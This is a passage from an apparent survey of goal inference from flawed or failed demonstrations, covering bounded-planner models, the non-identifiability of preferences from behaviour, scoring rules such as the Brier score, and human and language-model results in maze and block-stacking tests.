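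### Demonstrators that do not match the model

SIPS had an advantage in this comparison because the suboptimal recordings came from a bounded planner with the same search settings that SIPS assumed. The Boltzmann baseline could not represent the mistakes this planner made.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also ran SIPS on demonstrators that did not match its assumptions. The table shows how often it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions. Guessing would give 33% in the maze and 20% in block stacking.

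| Demonstrator | Maze | Block stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded planner, as assumed | 73% | 87% |
| Bounded planner with shorter searches | 53% | 70% |
| Bounded planner with a better heuristic | 90% | – |
| Bounded planner with a worse heuristic | – | 43% |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Human players | 79% | 73% |

The planners with shorter searches examined an average of eight states before acting, while SIPS assumed 38. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy partly to these agents behaving almost randomly, which would make their goals hard for any observer to infer. Their supplementary results suggest that it mattered more that SIPS overestimated how far the agents looked ahead. When SIPS assumed the correct, shorter searches, its accuracy on these agents was 73% in the maze and 80% in block stacking.

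The result for human players is the most encouraging one, because nobody knows what planning algorithm people use. But the five volunteers' recordings leave out failed runs, so they show that SIPS can infer goals when people take detours but don't test it on human failures. The robustness tables cover only SIPS, so it is unclear whether the Boltzmann observer would have done just as well on the same players. A fairer comparison would test every observer on demonstrators generated from each observer's model and on human players who sometimes fail.

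*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a method which assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from that assumption, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) notes that, even with unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption is guaranteed to identify the behaviour that would serve the demonstrator best only if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. A demonstrator that slips occasionally meets this condition, but a planner that would waste its key at the red door on most attempts does not. Seeing that planner repeat its mistake would only make a Boltzmann observer more certain of the wrong gem.

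By contrast, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in α. But a wide class of models is not robust to even a small error in how much the agent discounts the future or in the rules of the environment. These results assume that the observer knows the agent's behaviour in full. With a recording of only twenty actions, α still greatly affects how confident the observer should be.

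### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from flaws

The observer that was unsure how the demonstrator planned could still identify the red gem, but it was choosing between only two goals and two kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined the case where the observer allows any goal and any way of planning.

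They give the observer the best possible evidence by assuming it knows the agent's full *policy*, meaning what the agent would do in every state. They describe the agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces the known policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it receives will always fit.

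So in the maze, an agent that uses up its key on the red gem's door might want the red gem and plan badly, want the yellow gem and plan even worse, or want to avoid all gems and plan well. More recordings would not show which is true, because the observer already knows everything the agent would do.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that at least three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

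- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces these actions regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for exactly the actions it takes, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for exactly the actions it takes, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image in which the agent wants the opposite and always pursues the opposite of what it wants. These two reversals add almost nothing to the length, so an observer who relies on simplicity cannot tell a person's goals from their opposites.

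Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They leave this as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of known biases and by disagreement about what counts as rational. Their main conclusion does not depend on it, because it requires only that the absurd explanations be among the simplest. The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

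An observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, because it cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and what mistakes they made. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants who inferred someone's preferences explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, much as the researchers' model did. The model allowed for false beliefs and for plans that people make and then abandon when temptation is near.

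### What the result means for a test

The theorem is correct, but most tests do not meet its conditions. The designer supplies a short list of candidate goals, so the observer cannot answer that the agent wanted to use up the key. The observer can also assign a probability close to zero to a planner that skilfully pursues the opposite of its goal, although such a planner is possible in principle. The designer chose the goal in advance and can therefore compare the observer's answer with the correct one.

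The theorem still affects what a score means, because an observer does well partly when its assumptions about goals and mistakes match the way the designer produced the demonstrations. Two observers who reason perfectly can disagree about the red door if one expects a Boltzmann agent and the other a bounded planner. A designer should therefore decide whether to tell observers how the demonstrator plans. The test then measures whether they can apply that knowledge or, if they aren't told, also whether they expect the right kind of mistake.

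The list of candidate goals is also an assumption, and newer methods relax it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends SIPS to block stacking without a fixed list of words. It proposes words based on the visible blocks, then checks them by inverse planning. Seeing "i" on top of "nk" might suggest "pink", but if the agent then puts a "t" on the "p", it would have to remove the "t" to spell "pink", so that word becomes less likely. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes further and represents a robot's possible tasks as open-ended Python programs. With more candidate goals, more of them will fit any given behaviour, so the result depends more on the prior.

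The problem is more serious outside a test, because nobody has assigned the goal. One approach is to estimate preferences and flaws together but allow only a few kinds of flaw, as Abels and colleagues did with language models in shared-resource games. They warn that in a game where players must guess what their partner will do, a wrong expectation could look like a preference. For instance, a player who contributes little because it expects to be exploited might appear selfish.

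Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples whose true reward is known, so they don't need a model of the planner. They prove that with enough data the network's predictions become as accurate as the evidence allows. The method came close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and it worked even when the demonstrations in simulated robot tasks were very poor.

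This does not contradict the theorem, because the labels provide the information that behaviour lacks. But the approach requires new demonstrators to go wrong in the same ways as those in the training data, and somebody has to know the true rewards. That is easy when a player has been told which gem to fetch, but much harder for what people want from their own lives. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change people's answers about this.

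### Can language models supply the missing assumptions?

Armstrong later suggested that language models could fill this gap, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing that is full of descriptions of what people want and how they fail to get it. He was responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. For example, when Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, nobody would seriously propose that he was trying to lose and failed.

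Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but pointed out that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and had sometimes won by accident. The context distinguishes the two cases. Armstrong gave the language model GPT-3 two short descriptions in which Kasparov makes the same weak queen move, once against Deep Blue for $700,000 and once against a daughter he wants to encourage. Asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered yes in the first case, and in the second that he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying the game.

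These answers are sensible, but they do not show that the model inferred anything from the move, because most readers would give the same two answers without the queen move. In terms of Bayes' rule, GPT-3 supplied a reasonable prior, but flawed behaviour is hard to interpret mostly because of the likelihood. A better test would change the move but keep the context the same, for example by replacing a blunder that a tired grandmaster might make with one that only makes sense as a gift.

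*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the likelihood. The researchers first asked language models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen, using 9,831 problems from an existing dataset. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, so the model predicted much more rational behaviour than people showed. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

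They then reversed the task. The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which best showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier experiment. The correlation was 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. People interpreting such choices also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so the model appears to have picked up the same mistaken assumption.

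This partly supports Armstrong's idea. The models had absorbed an assumption that people also use when inferring preferences from choices, which is that people choose well. But that assumption is wrong for the key and the door. None of the 47 choices had to be a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would switch assumptions after seeing a plan fail, as people do when they watch the maze. The models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

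A designer could test this by asking the model which gem the agent wants, and also how likely someone who wants the red gem is to open that door and how likely someone who wants the yellow gem is to open it. A model that rates the action as more likely for someone who wants yellow is reasoning like a Boltzmann observer. If it rates the action as far more likely for someone who wants red but still answers "yellow", it is combining the evidence incorrectly.

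## Scoring an observer's answer

An observer can name one goal, name several or give a probability for each possible goal. The test designer has to choose how to score these answers and whether to compare them with the demonstrator's true goal, a reference model's posterior or people's judgments. Either choice can change which observer scores best.

### Naming one goal or several

The simplest score is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of cases in which the observer ranks the true goal first. Observers often rate several goals as equally likely, so planning researchers usually let them return all the goals tied for first and count the answer as correct if it includes the true goal. This gives *set-based accuracy*.

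Suppose there are 20 candidate goals and the observer returns four, including the true one. That answer counts as correct, even though it leaves four possibilities. An observer that always returned all 20 would score 100%. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, therefore also report the *spread*, which is the average number of goals returned, and the *precision*. An answer's precision is one divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and zero if it is not. The four-goal answer has a precision of 0.25, and returning all 20 gives 0.05. Random guessing also averages 0.05, however many goals the observer picks.

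The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. When Gusmão and colleagues revealed only 10% of the actions, one language model scored higher than a conventional planning method on set-based accuracy (67% to 45%) but lower on precision (28% to 39%).

Precision has a weakness too, because it doesn't reward an observer for recognising a tie between goals. If the evidence supports four goals equally, an observer that returns all four scores 0.25 every time. An observer that picks one of the four at random scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it also averages 0.25.

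### Credit for every goal the evidence supports

Meneguzzi and colleagues deal with ties through the set of acceptable goals described earlier, which they call the *reference solution set*. If *C*(*g*) is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *g*, and *C*(*g* | *o*) the cost of the cheapest one that includes the observed actions in order, the set contains every goal for which

*C*(*g* | *o*) / *C*(*g*) ≤ cost of the demonstrator's plan / *C*(true goal)

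In the earlier grid example, where the agent took seven steps to a goal three steps away, the limit is 7/3. The other goal has a ratio of 9/3, so only the true goal is in the set. For an optimal demonstrator, the limit is 1, and a goal is in the set only if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for reaching it.

The observer's score is the *agreement ratio*, which is the number of goals in both its answer and the reference set divided by the number in at least one of them. The table compares the measures when there are 20 candidate goals and the evidence supports four of them equally.

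| The observer returns | Set-based accuracy | Average precision | Agreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four goals | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| All 20 candidates | 100% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Only the agreement ratio identifies the best answer, but it gives a goal that barely meets the limit the same weight as one that fits perfectly. An inefficient demonstrator also raises the limit for every goal.

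The sets are also hard to calculate. In the grid environment with suboptimal plans, the average set grew from 1.4 goals when the record included 30% of the actions to 2.0 when it included all of them. An exact calculation could not produce this growth, because additional actions can only make a goal harder to fit to the record. The sets probably grew because Meneguzzi and colleagues computed them with weighted A\*, which does not always find the optimal plan.

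A failed demonstration has no completed plan to supply the limit. Choosing a limit by hand would not help, because the definition excludes any goal that no plan can reach after the observed actions. Once the agent in the maze has wasted its key, it can no longer reach the red gem, so an observer that correctly names the red gem as the goal gets no credit.

### Scoring probabilities

Suppose the evidence supports three goals with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One observer reports these probabilities, while another reports that it is certain of the first goal. Each observer's top choice is right 60% of the time, so top-1 accuracy cannot distinguish them. But anyone who relies on the second observer gets no warning that its answer will be wrong in 40% of cases.

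The *Brier score* does distinguish them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For a single answer it is

*B* = Σ (*p*(*g*) − *e*(*g*))²

The sum runs over all candidate goals. *p*(*g*) is the probability the observer reports for goal *g*, and *e*(*g*) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. The score is 0 if the observer is certain of the right goal and 2 if it is certain of a wrong one, so lower is better. Some researchers reverse the sign so that higher is better, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use.

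| True goal | Probability | Score for reporting 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Score for certainty in the first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Expected score | | 0.54 | 0.80 |

An observer that gave each goal a probability of one third would always score 0.67, so the overconfident observer does worse than one that has learned nothing from the recording. Brier thought a little experience with the score would convince forecasters that giving only probabilities of zero and one is not to their advantage.

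Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *strictly proper* if an observer can get the best expected result only by reporting the probabilities it really believes. The Brier score has this property. If the evidence supports probabilities *q*(*g*), the expected score is

1 − Σ *q*(*g*)² + Σ (*p*(*g*) − *q*(*g*))²

The first two terms give the best score any observer can expect, 0.54 in the example, and depend only on how ambiguous the recording is. The last term is the squared distance between the observer's answer and the correct posterior. For the overconfident observer it is 0.26, which is the whole difference between 0.54 and 0.80.

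The *logarithmic score*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true goal, is also strictly proper. It penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily, since an observer that gives the true goal a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score. This is a practical problem with language models, which may round a small probability down to zero. The designer can set a minimum probability or use the Brier score, whose worst possible score is 2.

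Top-1 accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. An observer maximises its expected score by reporting its true probabilities for each goal, but it scores just as well if it exaggerates them, as long as the same goal stays in first place.

### The average probability of the true goal

Many studies report the average probability that an observer gives to the true goal. This score rewards overconfidence. In the example, the honest observer has an expected score of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while the one that claims certainty has an expected score of 0.60. Brehmer and Gneiting show that when there are two possible outcomes, the best strategy under this kind of score is always to report 0 or 1.

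An observer can raise the average probability it gives the true goal by overstating its confidence, which affects the comparison between SIPS and the Boltzmann baseline with advance access. After three quarters of the actions in the maze, SIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.61 and the baseline gave it 0.42, but the baseline ranked that gem first in 80% of cases, compared with 74% for SIPS. If the baseline had reported certainty in its first choice every time, its average would have risen to 0.80, above that of SIPS, even though it had inferred nothing more about the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did well to report both measures, but a Brier score would have shown whether the extra confidence of SIPS was justified.

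Paying people according to the same measure can influence their answers. Alanqary and colleagues paid viewers in proportion to the probability their answers gave the true goal. Viewers selected the gem or gems that seemed most likely, and the researchers divided the probability equally among them, or among all three if the viewer chose "I don't know". A viewer who thought the gems had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would expect a score of 0.60 from selecting the likeliest gem and 0.45 from selecting the likeliest two, so they would expect to earn more by selecting one. Under the Brier score, the same viewer should have selected two. The instructions asked for the most likely gem anyway, so the payment may not have changed the answers much, but selecting only one gem is not evidence that a viewer was certain.

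### When to score the answer

A score taken only at the end of a recording doesn't show whether the observer recognised the goal in time to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore scored answers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each recording. Alanqary and colleagues paused the maze animations at moments they chose, and the block-stacking animations after every two actions.

Scoring the answer at fixed fractions of the recording works poorly for failed demonstrations, because they have no natural end. Suppose the agent wastes its key on the eighth action. If the designer stops recording after ten actions, the points at one quarter, one half and three quarters all come before the mistake. If the recording continues to 20 actions while the agent wanders, two of those points come after it. Scoring the answer just before and just after the action that makes the goal unreachable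 works better, because the change between the two shows how the observer interpreted the mistake.

The share of a recording that has elapsed is different from its observability. In the planning tests, a record with 30% observability contains a random 30% of the actions and may include the last one, which often reveals the goal. An observer that has watched only the first 30% of a recording has not seen the last action. Answers given at different moments of the same recording are not independent, so answers at ten pauses in one animation provide much less evidence than answers about ten animations.

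### Comparing answers with a reference posterior

Even a strictly proper score depends on luck when the designer compares answers with the true goal. In the example with three goals, the overconfident observer gets the better Brier score on 60% of recordings. If every recording were equally ambiguous, the honest observer would need about 25 of them for its average lead to reach two standard errors. Many hand-designed tests are smaller. For example, Alanqary and colleagues had 16 animations per environment.

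Measuring an answer's distance from a reference posterior removes this source of luck, because the overconfident observer is 0.26 away from that posterior on every recording, whichever goal is true. It also lets the designer penalise an observer for naming the right goal before the evidence supports it.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) includes an optimal reference model that uses Bayes' rule to calculate an agent's likely preferences. The paper also tests a language model in two setups. In one, the language model estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and ordinary arithmetic combines the estimates. In the other, the language model also combines them. Comparing the two setups distinguishes errors about how agents behave from errors in combining the evidence.

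The weakness of this approach is that the reference may be wrong. If it assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent but the demonstrator is a bounded planner, an observer that answers correctly loses points for differing from the reference.

### Comparing answers with people's

Cognitive scientists often calculate the correlation between an observer's probabilities and people's average judgments, using Pearson's *r*. An *r* of 1 means the two rise and fall together along a straight line, but not that they are equal. If people's average judgments for three goals are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an observer that answers 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275 gets a perfect correlation, even though it hardly favours any goal over the others.

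A high correlation can also hide an important error. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' recordings, a Boltzmann observer reached *r* = 0.80 with people's judgments while still giving a high probability to the wrong gem after the agent had turned back. Alanqary and colleagues reported the correlation separately for each kind of mistake, which helps. They had fitted each model's settings to people's answers, so they also checked that the result did not depend on a few lucky settings. A language model without such fitting is at a disadvantage in this comparison.

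Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the viewers are sure of the red gem and half are sure of the yellow one, the average is the same as if everyone were undecided. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, recommend collecting graded judgments from each person and comparing the full distribution of answers with the model's. They also distinguish disagreement caused by ambiguous evidence from disagreement caused by different readings of the question. The second kind is a risk in tests of failure. After the agent has locked the red gem away, "Which gem does it want?" could mean the gem it set out to get or the one it will go for now.

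### Truth, ideal posterior or human opinion

The choice of target hardly matters on easy recordings, because the agent goes straight to a gem and every target gives that gem the highest probability. On failed demonstrations, the most probable gem can differ from one target to another. In the earlier made-up example of the wasted key, the red gem's probability was 2% under the Boltzmann posterior and 97% under the bounded planner's. The table shows how two observers would score by squared distance from each target.

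| Observer's probability for red | True goal (red) | Boltzmann posterior | Bounded-planner posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.002 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.92 | 0 | 1.81 |

People who watched the similar maze animation agreed with the first observer. A designer who used only the Boltzmann posterior would conclude that people and the better observer were both bad at inferring goals.

Scoring answers against the true goal can also be misleading. An agent that wants the yellow gem may occasionally open the red gem's door by accident, so the bounded planner's posterior still gives yellow a probability of 3%. When this happens, an observer that answers "red" is wrong even though it reasoned well. Such cases are rare enough to do little harm over many recordings sampled from a realistic demonstrator. But a designer who draws 16 recordings by hand might include several, and then the observer with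 the best judgment may not get the best average score.

Human opinion matters most when there is no independent right answer. Ying and colleagues argue this for questions about morality, humour and social appropriateness, and accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive where a correct answer exists. In their study, 117 people judged items from nine AI benchmarks, two of them tests of theory of mind, and agreed with the official label only 69.7% of the time on average. For goal inference, people's answers are a useful check on the test. If most viewers reject the goal the designer had in mind, the recording probably does not show that goal clearly.

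People are a less reliable standard for explaining what went wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked viewers whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two animations they watched. Viewers noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in block stacking, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. They could often tell what the agent wanted without being able to say how it had gone wrong, so a test should score the two separately.

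The right target therefore depends on the purpose of the test. An assistant has to find out what the person really wants, so the true goal is the natural target. Some household tests also score the help the assistant gives. To test whether an observer draws the right conclusion from limited evidence, a designer needs a reference posterior, preferably from more than one model of the demonstrator. Human judgments are the right target for a model meant to explain or imitate how people understand each other.

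## Gridworld and block-stacking tests

Most of the evidence on how people interpret an agent's mistakes comes from two small environments, a maze with gems and a set of lettered blocks. Researchers have since adapted both to test observers who are not given a list of possible goals, and to test language models. Others use gridworlds for a harder problem, in which the observer must infer how much an agent values each square.

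### Doors, Keys and Gems

In the maze, an agent uses single-use keys to reach one of three gems. Both the agent and the observer know the rules and the whole layout, so the agent's mistakes never come from being wrong about where something is.

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared algorithms' and people's judgments of an agent's goal in this maze. Eight people watched ten recordings, six of them suboptimal or failed, and judged the goal every six steps. The answers from SIPS, the algorithm that assumes a bounded planner, correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments. The Boltzmann baseline's answers correlated at only 0.51, even though it had advance access to the recordings.

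SIPS and the Boltzmann baseline differ on one recording, in which an agent that wants the blue gem picks up one key and then has to go back for another. SIPS rated the yellow gem more likely at first, then switched to blue when the agent turned back, because it models the agent as a bounded planner and treats turning back as a sign of a new plan. People's judgments changed in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. The Boltzmann baseline was slow to switch because it assumes that an agent may undo its last move by chance.

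Eight people is a very small sample. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also designed the recordings to show notable detours and failures, so the gap between the two correlations would probably be smaller for ordinary behaviour.

Alanqary and colleagues followed this with a larger experiment. Their 16 maze animations fall into four groups. In the first, the agent takes an efficient route. In the second, it uses up its keys and can no longer reach the gem. In the third, it has to go back for a key, and in the fourth, it takes a few false steps and corrects itself. The researchers recruited 20 people online, showed each of them all 16 animations, and analysed the answers of 18.

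The full model fitted people's answers best overall, with a correlation of 0.87, and also fitted best for both kinds of planning mistake. The other models included versions that each left out one kind of mistake. When the agent's only mistakes were slips, two simpler models did slightly better: the Boltzmann model and a version in which the agent plans perfectly but sometimes slips. Both did much worse on planning mistakes. The version without slips did badly when the agent slipped.

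The full model can explain a false step in more than one way, so it may have done slightly worse on slips because it treated some stray moves as the start of a short-sighted plan for another gem. The difference could also be due to chance, because each group contains only about four animations.

The full model had more settings to fit to people's answers than the others, which gave it some advantage, but it also beat the Boltzmann model under most of the settings that Alanqary and colleagues tried. The Boltzmann model fitted people's answers best at α = 0.125, the lowest value they tested. At that value, it treats the agent as almost random. An agent choosing between two actions takes the one that saves a step only 53% of the time.

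### Block Words

In Block Words, the block-stacking environment, the observer knows that the agent is trying to spell one of five words. Alanqary and colleagues again made 16 animations, in which the agent works efficiently, misspells the word, buries a block it will need, or slips. They analysed data from 27 of the 32 people they recruited. Each person watched ten of the animations, so about 17 people judged each one.

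When the agent built "paer", viewers identified "pear" as the goal as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and they kept that answer while the agent corrected the order. The full model did the same. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

| | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate goals | 3 gems | 5 words |
| People analysed | 18 | 27 |
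| Full model's correlation with people | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Goal out of reach | Full model best | Not included |
| Planning mistakes the agent can undo | Full model best | Simpler models slightly better |
| Slips | Simpler models slightly better | Simpler models slightly better |
| Misspelled goal | Not included | Full model best |

The full model's advantage in Block Words thus comes mainly from the misspellings. None of these animations shows an irreversible failure, so the only human data on such failures come from the maze, where 18 people judged one group of animations and the pilot included a few recordings.

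### Goals without a list

A list of five words helps an observer a lot. Someone who sees "paer" and knows that "pear" is on the list can easily recognise the misspelling. Without the list, the observer would also have to consider that the agent might be building part of a longer word.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* tests people's goal inference without giving them a list of possible goals. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. One hundred people each watched eight of 16 scenarios. Whenever the video paused, they could add or remove guesses, and the researchers divided the probability equally among the guesses that remained.

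Correlation is a poor measure of agreement when there are hundreds of possible words, because two observers look similar just by giving most words a probability of zero. The study instead uses an overlap score. It adds up the smaller of the two observers' probabilities for each word, then divides that by the sum of the larger ones. Identical answers score 1, and observers who agree on half of their probability score 0.33.

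When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the overlap between the halves was 0.44. The open-ended version of SIPS, which proposes words from the visible letters and then checks them by inverse planning, had an overlap of 0.35 with people. It did best when it tracked only two words at a time. Exact inverse planning over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing the visible letters without any inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32.

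A simple rule for completing words resembled people about as closely as exact inverse planning did. In most scenarios, the letters alone are enough for a reasonable guess. The exceptions are scenarios designed so that the agent's moves would be irrational if its goal were one of the obvious words. In one of them, "make", "fake" and "take" all seem possible until the agent puts the "m" on top of the "f". An agent that wanted "make" or "fake" would have had little reason to do this, so "take" becomes more likely. People and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than the word-completion rule in these scenarios, which is the best evidence in the study that people consider how the agent would plan.

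Other scenarios begin with moves that suggest the wrong word. People were slow to give up their first guesses, and in one case still favoured "atom" and "custom" after the evidence favoured other words. Exact inference largely avoids this error because it evaluates every word from the start.

An observer in an open-ended test can fail because it never thought of the right word. This is more likely with the study's uncommon goals, such as "chump" and "banish". A designer can distinguish this failure from misinterpreting the actions by asking for free guesses first and then showing a list that contains the true word. If the observer still rejects the true word, it is misinterpreting the actions. Models whose prior used everyday word frequencies matched people poorly, because people playing a word game expect rarer words.

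In all four types of scenario, the agent's early moves may be misleading, but they serve its goal and are not mistakes. It is still unclear how well people recognise a failed attempt at a goal that nobody has listed for them.

### Language models in the maze

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on new versions of the maze. They also built LIRAS, a hybrid system in which a language model translates the written rules into PDDL, describes the kind of agent involved, and reads the pictures one grid square at a time. An inverse-planning program then calculates the probabilities.

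The mazes contain four gems, and the written rules change from one version to the next. A door may need one key or two, a key may open every door of its colour, or it may open only doors of a different colour. In another version, two agents cooperate to fetch a gem for one of them. Twenty people per version rated how likely each gem was to be the goal.

The researchers also used two older experiments. In the food-truck task, observers judge what a student wants and believes. In the other, an astronaut crosses coloured terrain to reach a space station and may collect packages on the way. Observers judge how hard each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is. The table shows each system's correlation with people's average judgments. The last column shows how well two halves of the human sample agreed, where the researchers had individual answers.

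| Task | LIRAS | o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Maze: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Maze: keys for other colours | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Maze: two agents | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.01 | – |
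| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.23 | – |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.11 | – |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.17 | 0.02 | – |

These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which describes LIRAS as better than the alternatives in every domain. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was ahead of LIRAS in two of the five mazes and on the cost of terrain. The only large gap between the two in the mazes was for reusable keys. LIRAS had a much clearer advantage in the food-truck task and in judging the value of the packages.

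The result for reusable keys is the most informative because every scenario with changed key rules is paired with one that has the same pictures but the ordinary rules. In one pair, the agent walks past some nearby keys towards a blue key further away. If each key works once, this suggests gem B, since an agent that wanted any other gem would have taken the closer keys. If keys are reusable, the distant key also opens the way to gem A, so A and B are about equally likely. People and LIRAS changed their answers accordingly, but the language models still chose B alone.

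Ying and colleagues tested whether Gemini did poorly only because it misread the pictures. They gave it LIRAS's symbolic description and asked it to judge the goals itself. Its correlations with people's judgments in the mazes ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, still well below those of the full system. They did not run this test on o3, so misreading the pictures may explain more of its errors.

The tasks suit LIRAS particularly well. Hand-built inverse-planning models could already predict people's answers in the older experiments. More importantly, the new mazes vary the rules but not how badly the agent plans. LIRAS also assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, the same assumption that produced the wrong answer about the gem in the earlier maze with the wasted key. Its high scores here are therefore not evidence that it would infer the goal behind a failed attempt.

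The closest test of newer models uses only block stacking, described in text. Gusmão and colleagues gave four language models the rules of block stacking in PDDL, about 20 candidate goals and part or all of a plan. The table shows how often each observer included the true goal in the set it returned, and its precision when the plan was complete. The comparison method counts *landmarks*, steps that every plan for a goal must include.

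| Observer | 10% of actions shown | All actions shown | Precision with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 41% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.4% | 23% | 22% |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4 improved as it saw more of the plan, but it sometimes got the blocks' positions wrong. In one case it had every action and still got the final tower of ten blocks wrong. Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company, did better. This may be partly because it wrote far more before finishing its answer. Across all the environments in the study, it produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The ranking may therefore reflect how much reasoning each model did as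 much as its ability.

These plans all reach their goals, and Gusmão and colleagues excluded records with false actions. No published study appears to have given current language models the failed recordings from the maze. Such a test would be easy to set up because Alanqary and colleagues already have human judgments for their animations, and the environments exist in PDDL, so a designer could present each recording as text to avoid misread pictures. The most useful comparison would be between a model's answers before and after the agent uses its key on the wrong door.

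### Recovering a reward function

A goal is one item on a list of possible goals, whereas a reward function gives a value to every square. An observer that recovers the reward function also learns what the agent would want if it could not have its first choice, which would help an assistant once the red gem is unreachable.

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent does, and if every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Researchers therefore usually have a program plan with the inferred function and measure how much of the true reward it collects, rather than comparing the two functions number by number.

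Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used this score in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carry a reward or a penalty. Moves occasionally go sideways by accident. One demonstrator plans optimally, and five have a bias:

- The naive agent gives in to a small reward on the way to a large one.
- The sophisticated agent foresees this temptation and takes a longer, riskier route around it.
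- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident agent underestimates the risk of an accidental move.
- The underconfident agent overestimates that risk.

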